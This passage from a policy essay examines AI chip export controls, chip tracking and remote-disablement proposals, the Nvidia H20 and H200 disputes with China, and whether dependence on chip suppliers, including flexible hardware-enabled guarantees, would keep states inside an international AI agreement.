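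Foster says Nvidia told him something different in private. He says the company's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software checks "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since made its own version compulsory for some foreign customers. It is now hard to argue that checking a cooperative customer's chips is infeasible. The industry's request for testing is more persuasive on the separate question of whether the checks would work against a deceptive owner.

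Cost seems a weaker objection. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill's requirements to cost private companies less than the federal threshold for a major mandate, roughly $200 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre business earns more than that in revenue each day.

Transformer describes a more serious commercial worry, that foreign governments might distrust tracked chips and buy from someone else. This resembles the fear that supplier dependence would hurt F-35 sales, though Lockheed Martin has so far lost few orders over it. Buyers of AI chips also currently have few equally good alternatives. The risk would grow if Chinese chips improved or if tracking became a step towards remote disablement, as Foster's plan for operating licences might suggest.

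By early December the Chip Security Act was close to passing in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, though the bill still needed votes and a signature. Faisal describes the negotiated version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it seems to have kept the choice between locating chips by signal and counting them.

### Jets, lithography machines and chips compared

Supplier dependence is much weaker for an AI chip than for a fighter or an EUV machine. The entries below on decline are rough because no owner of any of the three is known to have been completely cut off by the supplier.

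| | F-35 fighters | EUV lithography machines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for fresh data | High in war, for threat libraries | High, for constant adjustment | Low; old drivers keep working |
| Consumables | Tyres, seals, engine parts and many others | Tin, and a collector mirror about once a year | Almost none besides electricity and cooling |
| Specialist repair | Approved depots and makers | ASML engineers and parts from very few suppliers | Useful, but owners can set faulty chips aside |
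| Number of units | More than 1,300 | 314 in use, by ASML's count | Many millions |
| Decline without support | Months to a few years | Weeks to about a year | Perhaps a tenth of the stock each year |

Control depends as much on the number of units as on their need for upkeep. ASML can monitor 314 room-sized machines individually. An AI chip is small enough to carry by hand, and a buyer needs thousands before the purchase matters much, so an exporter can lose track of a few hundred without noticing. Tracking software is also more attractive for chips, because no government could send inspectors to count millions of them often enough.

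### Breakdowns against missing new chips

A simple calculation shows how a cut-off would affect a country that kept its chips but received no more. Let f be the fraction of chips that fail each year, and g the fraction by which a rival's stock grows. After t years, the share of the original stock still working is:

(1 − f)^t

The country's stock relative to its rival's, compared with where it started, is:

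((1 − f) / (1 + g))^t

The best public evidence for f comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days and that faults in the chips' memory did so 72 times. If each of these had been a permanent failure, the yearly rate would be:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

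So f is about 9%. This is probably too high for ordinary failures, since engineers can return some chips to service. It may be too low for old chips that nobody can repair.

Nvidia's sales give a rough value for g. Its data-centre revenue reached $51 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, 66% more than a year earlier (Eberly, *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*). A year later, data centres supplied about 93% of the company's $115.8 billion revenue, or roughly $108 billion, so data-centre sales had slightly more than doubled. If yearly additions to a stock keep doubling, the stock soon doubles each year, so g is about 1 for a rival that buys in line with the market.

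| Years without new chips | Original stock still working | Relative to rival, if no chips failed | Relative to rival, with 9% failing each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 46% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 75% | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 62% | 3% | 2% |

Most of the relative loss comes from the missing new chips. Because the two effects multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the loss between them. The share due to missing new chips is:

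ln(1 + g) / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 − f)) = 0.693 / 0.787 ≈ 88%

Breakdowns account for the other 12%. If the loss of repairs tripled the failure rate to 27%, the lack of new chips would still account for 69%. The two causes would contribute equally only if half the chips failed every year.

A value of 1 for g is probably low, because newer chips do more computing for the same money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing power had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which makes g about 2.3 and raises the share due to missing new chips to 93%. But growth may slow as factories and power supplies reach their limits, and a cut-off would then do less damage.

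The calculation also assumes that the country gets no new chips. If it could make, smuggle or otherwise obtain chips equal to half its existing stock each year, it would have about 35% of what it started with after three years, instead of 9%. Access to other suppliers would therefore undermine a cut-off far more than good repair work would.

Three years after a cut-off, the country would still have three-quarters of its chips, and better software might let those chips do more than the full stock did at the start. It could keep running its existing models and train new ones of similar size, so the cut-off would mainly prevent it from keeping up.

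The AI Overwatch Act relies on this effect. For at least 18 months, it would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Faisal reports. With the values above, a country with no other source of chips would fall to about 31% of its starting position in 18 months. China should fall less, because it makes some AI chips, gets others through smugglers and can rent some abroad.

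## Would dependence on a supplier keep a state in an AI agreement?

Dependence on foreign AI chips would make it harder for a state to leave an AI agreement, but probably wouldn't stop one that thought its security required it to leave. Much of the harm from losing its supplier would come late, because chips keep working without their maker. Controls shared by several governments could increase that harm and spread it more evenly, but nobody has built them yet, and China already distrusts chips that a foreign government might control.

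### The exit-cost argument

Suppose several states agree to limit how large an AI model anyone may train. One of them later sees an advantage in breaking free. If its data centres rely on chips, licences or rented computing power from other members, it risks losing them, and this may persuade it to stay. The loss is its exit cost, meaning what it gives up by leaving that it would have kept by staying. In its simplest form, the expected cost is:

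E = p × L × T

Here p is the chance that suppliers cut off support after the state leaves, L is the loss per year, and T is the number of years until the state has a substitute.

In an invented example where p is 60%, L is $20 billion a year and T is five years, the expected cost is $60 billion. If the state halves T by preparing in advance, and is so important to its suppliers that p is 30%, the expected cost falls to $15 billion. Because p, L and T are multiplied together, a very low value for any of them makes the expected cost small.

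### What the record implies for each factor

If a state announced its withdrawal, suppliers would know what it had done, so p should be higher than for most breaches of arms agreements. Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme within days of the first S-400 delivery. But suppliers also consider what they need from the buyer. American presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device while it was helping them in Afghanistan. A state might also cheat in secret while remaining a member, and then p would depend on whether anyone noticed.

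A supplier can end a cut-off before the buyer finds a substitute. Congress eased its embargo on Turkey after eight months, even though there was no settlement in Cyprus. T is therefore either how long the buyer needs to replace the supplier or how long the supplier maintains the cut-off, whichever is shorter.

A state cut off by its supplier would lose little at first if it owned its chips, since most of the harm comes from missing newer ones. Rented computing power would disappear at once, as the Starshield links did for Ukraine's fast drones. Even a large loss may not change a government's mind, as Turkey's refusal to leave Cyprus shows.

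The record on chipmaking supports the argument better, because substitutes take years to develop. Fujian Jinhua lost about five years after its foreign engineers left, and China still has no working replacement for ASML's EUV machines. But a state chooses when to leave an agreement, so it can stockpile first, as Chinese chip factories did before export rules tightened. Domestic chipmaking would shorten T more permanently, and an agreement that relied on foreign chips would give its members another reason to subsidise their own.

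### How large would the cost have to be?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to a formal test. They model two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI, and ask when either would gain by breaking the agreement first. Staying in is worth 1. Losing the race that follows a breach, or suffering a catastrophe during it, is worth 0. The agreement is stable if:

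U × (1 − D) × W < 1

Here U is the value of winning the race, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and W is the chance that the first to defect would otherwise win. If U is 1.5 and D is 10%, the agreement holds as long as W is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep W below that level. They support the 10% figure partly by citing a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

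Their model has no separate term for a supply cut-off, but adding one is simple. If leaving also costs the state c, the condition becomes:

U × (1 − D) × W − c < 1

Suppose a government values winning twice as highly as the agreement and expects a 75% chance of winning if it moves first. With D still at 10%, the first term is 1.35, so c would have to be more than 0.35. That is over a third of the distance between a catastrophe and the status quo, and none of the arms cut-offs since 1975 seems to have harmed a buyer nearly that much.

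A cut-off could do more by reducing W, because a state without new chips is less likely to win. In this example W would have to fall from 75% to below 56%. That is plausible if the race lasts several years, but much less so if it lasts a few months, because a state without new chips could lose half its position relative to a growing rival in the first year.

These results depend heavily on guesses about U and D. The model also probably overstates how stable agreements are, because it counts defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, a preference that makes racing more attractive.

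### The H20 dispute

The argument also assumes that states will become dependent. The nearest evidence is China's treatment of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them. CPO Magazine reports that officials had called the sales a "loophole" but changed their minds after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

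On CNBC that July, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said the aim of the decision was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang has argued more politely that sales keep Chinese customers reliant on the United States, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). Both men described supplier dependence as a benefit for the seller, in statements that Chinese officials could hear.

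On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

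Nvidia denied the allegation and then published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology.

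Reber's main example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to recover users' keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber also rejected the comparison between a kill switch in a chip and the features that let a phone's owner find or wipe it remotely, because the owner controls those features and can choose not to use them. He compared the kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

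Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips. Nvidia had an interest in protecting its sales in China and avoiding regulation in the United States, but its security argument is better than these motives might suggest. The argument is strongest against controls that are secret or held by one party. It is weaker against a published design that needs several parties' approval, although attackers could target any mechanism that can stop a chip.

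The denial did not satisfy the Chinese government. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using H20s, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks, which some Chinese leaders found insulting, had contributed to the decision. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending that October. The American ban explains some of the fall, but it had ended by the time the later quarter began.

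### From the H20 to the H200

The dispute continued over a more powerful chip, the H200. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The United States began reviewing applications individually in January 2026 and later approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The arrangement also put a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China.

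This time Beijing delayed the trade. In May, Nvidia still had no revenue from H200s in China. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relays a report that officials planned to let leading AI companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why. Beijing feared a cybersecurity risk and feared that large imports of American chips would hold back China's own chip industry.

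ByteDance and Tencent eventually received some H200s, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). By early November about 600,000 were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

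On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Washington was meanwhile restricting other routes. Its remote-access rule of 16 November requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what officials called an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (*US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026)). Later that month Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Asian countries (*Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026)). By early December Congress was close to banning sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

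### Can suspicion alone prevent dependence?

A buyer with no good alternative will probably come to depend on a supplier, even one it distrusts. Beijing had at least two reasons to limit imports, and one of them, protecting Chinese chipmakers, would have been enough even without any fear of a backdoor. It relaxed the limits in July 2026, when demand for computing power was rising fast, although nobody had resolved the security question.

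Chinese companies kept looking for Nvidia chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on overseas partners that rent out its chips, and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad because it cannot buy them at home becomes more exposed to a cut-off.

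Most countries have no equivalent of Huawei, so they would find it harder than China to refuse American chips. Even Denmark bought more F-35s during its dispute with Washington over Greenland.

Still, suspicion reduced China's official purchases even though nobody had shown that a switch existed. A real switch, written into an agreement, would give a wary state a much stronger reason to limit its purchases. It could sign the agreement but keep its most important work on domestic chips, so that it would lose little by leaving. The states with the strongest AI industries are the most able to do this, and they are also the ones whose membership matters most.

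### Who depends on whom?

American control over chips would do little to keep the United States in an agreement. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the United States would be unlikely to cut them off for following its own government's decision to leave. A smaller member that left could lose its supply, so other members might reasonably ask why they should accept a penalty that the most powerful member would escape.

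The United States also depends on other countries. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that members could deliberately keep it that way. Taiwan and the Netherlands could then penalize the United States. But both rely on American military protection, and the US government is already pressing the Netherlands over ASML's sales to China. China has more freedom to act. Its threat to restrict rare earths led the United States to suspend an export rule in 2025.

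A control that one government holds can also serve demands that have nothing to do with the agreement. Washington's new licence rule for five countries rests on a judgment about diversion, and not on any finding that their governments broke a promise. In Ukraine's Starshield dispute, nobody has even admitted giving the order. A state that expects such treatment has less to lose by leaving, because it might lose its supply anyway. If q is the chance of a cut-off while it remains a member, the cost of leaving becomes:

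E = (p − q) × L × T

In the earlier example, raising q, the chance that a loyal member is cut off, from zero to 20% reduces the cost of leaving from $60 billion to $40 billion. If the supplier were as likely to cut off a loyal member as a departing one, this cost would be zero, however dependent the state was. Each time a supplier uses its control in an unrelated dispute, it therefore gives every member that depends on it less reason to stay in the agreement.

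Nuclear power has a partial remedy for this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a country that complies with inspections can draw on it if exceptional circumstances prevent it from buying fuel elsewhere. Such a guarantee lowers q. A reserve of AI chips would work less well because chips go out of date quickly, so members would need a promise of continuing supply.

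### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device that no single government would control. They wrote the paper for ARIA, a British government research agency, and based the proposal on an idea by co-author David Dalrymple. The device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), has two parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, and can read all data and instructions going in or out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor.

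If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes the secret key it uses to sign its reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. This response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The processor could certify that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the model or the exact amount. An agreement could use the processor only for this and rely on other members to respond to cheating. Aarne and Petrie call this a verification-based agreement. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor would also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until it had passed safety tests. Governments would jointly sign any change to the rules. The processor would need new firmware periodically, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip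 if none arrived.

The ruleset version would considerably change what a state would lose by leaving. Its chips would still follow the old rules, and they could stop working within months if the other governments refused to sign new firmware. The same would be true of the United States if its own data centres used the devices. States that make chips could leave gradually by producing ordinary ones again, but this would give the others time to react.

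Much depends on whose signatures the processor requires. Aarne and Petrie suggest that all the major powers or blocs should have to approve a new rule, while fewer could extend the life of the existing ones. Each choice has a drawback:

| Signatures required | What it prevents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All approvers, for a new rule | A group of states changing the rules against another | The member least worried about a risk can block a rule against it |
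| Any one approver, to extend the old rules | One state shutting down everyone's chips | A state can secretly extend looser rules for its own data centres |
| A majority, to extend the old rules | One state secretly extending them | With three approvers, any two can make demands of the third |

Aarne and Petrie also describe a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power. This would address the uneven burden most directly, because a country behind in AI could use the threat of a shutdown to bargain for the leader to slow down or share its technology. In a crisis, however, one side might mistake a shutdown of its data centres for the start of a war.

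### Would rivals trust the device?

Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. If they could not agree on one design, they could pass everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device whenever the results differed. Aarne and Petrie imagine that this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand, their chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices would be:

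1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

For 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Breaking the limits on training would take many devices, but stealing a powerful model might take only one.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect high-security hardware and good verification methods to take several years. They accept that a chip often cannot detect how someone will use its results. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Governments would also have to deal with the many ordinary chips that already exist.

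The most serious danger is a failure that affects only one side. A state might bypass the rules on its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw. Its rivals would still have to follow the rules, and might need a long time to remove the restrictions from their own chips. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, because the other states could respond as soon as they detected cheating. Their analysis suggests that the design that is harder to leave may be less stable.

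Other proposals rely more on institutions. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the countries that dominate chipmaking share the benefits of AI with states that accept safety rules, and limit supplies for states that do not. Several governments would be in charge, but all of them would be suppliers. A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would instead gather AI chips in facilities that inspectors could monitor. A government that decided to leave could still expel the inspectors and keep any chips on its territory.

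### A penalty agreed in advance

Supporters of these controls can fairly reply that past cut-offs are poor models for an agreement. In most of them, the supplier alone decided what to demand, and Ukraine never learned what would restore its Starshield links. A treaty could define the breach, the penalty and how to end the penalty before any dispute. That would meet Schelling's requirements for a clear demand and a credible assurance. Member states' consent could also give the penalty a firmer legal basis than a unilateral cut-off, which might breach contracts or trade rules.

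The Pressler Amendment is a close precedent. It announced its condition five years before the cut-off, and Pakistan still built nuclear weapons. But Pakistan had not agreed to the condition, which placed no limit on India. An AI agreement would also restrain each member's rivals, so a state that left would lose that protection as well as its chips. Losing both is a better reason to expect states to stay than losing the chips alone.

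A written penalty may go unenforced, as the State Department's lenient handling of arms violations shows. An expiring licence would make such leniency harder, because support would end unless someone renewed it. But whoever granted renewals could use each one to demand something else, unless several governments had to agree before a member could lose its licence.

The treaty would also have to specify whether leaving counts as a breach. Many treaties let members withdraw lawfully. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If an AI treaty allowed the same, a penalty for cheating would not apply to a state that withdrew with proper notice, but penalizing withdrawal too might lead states that fear being trapped to refuse to join.
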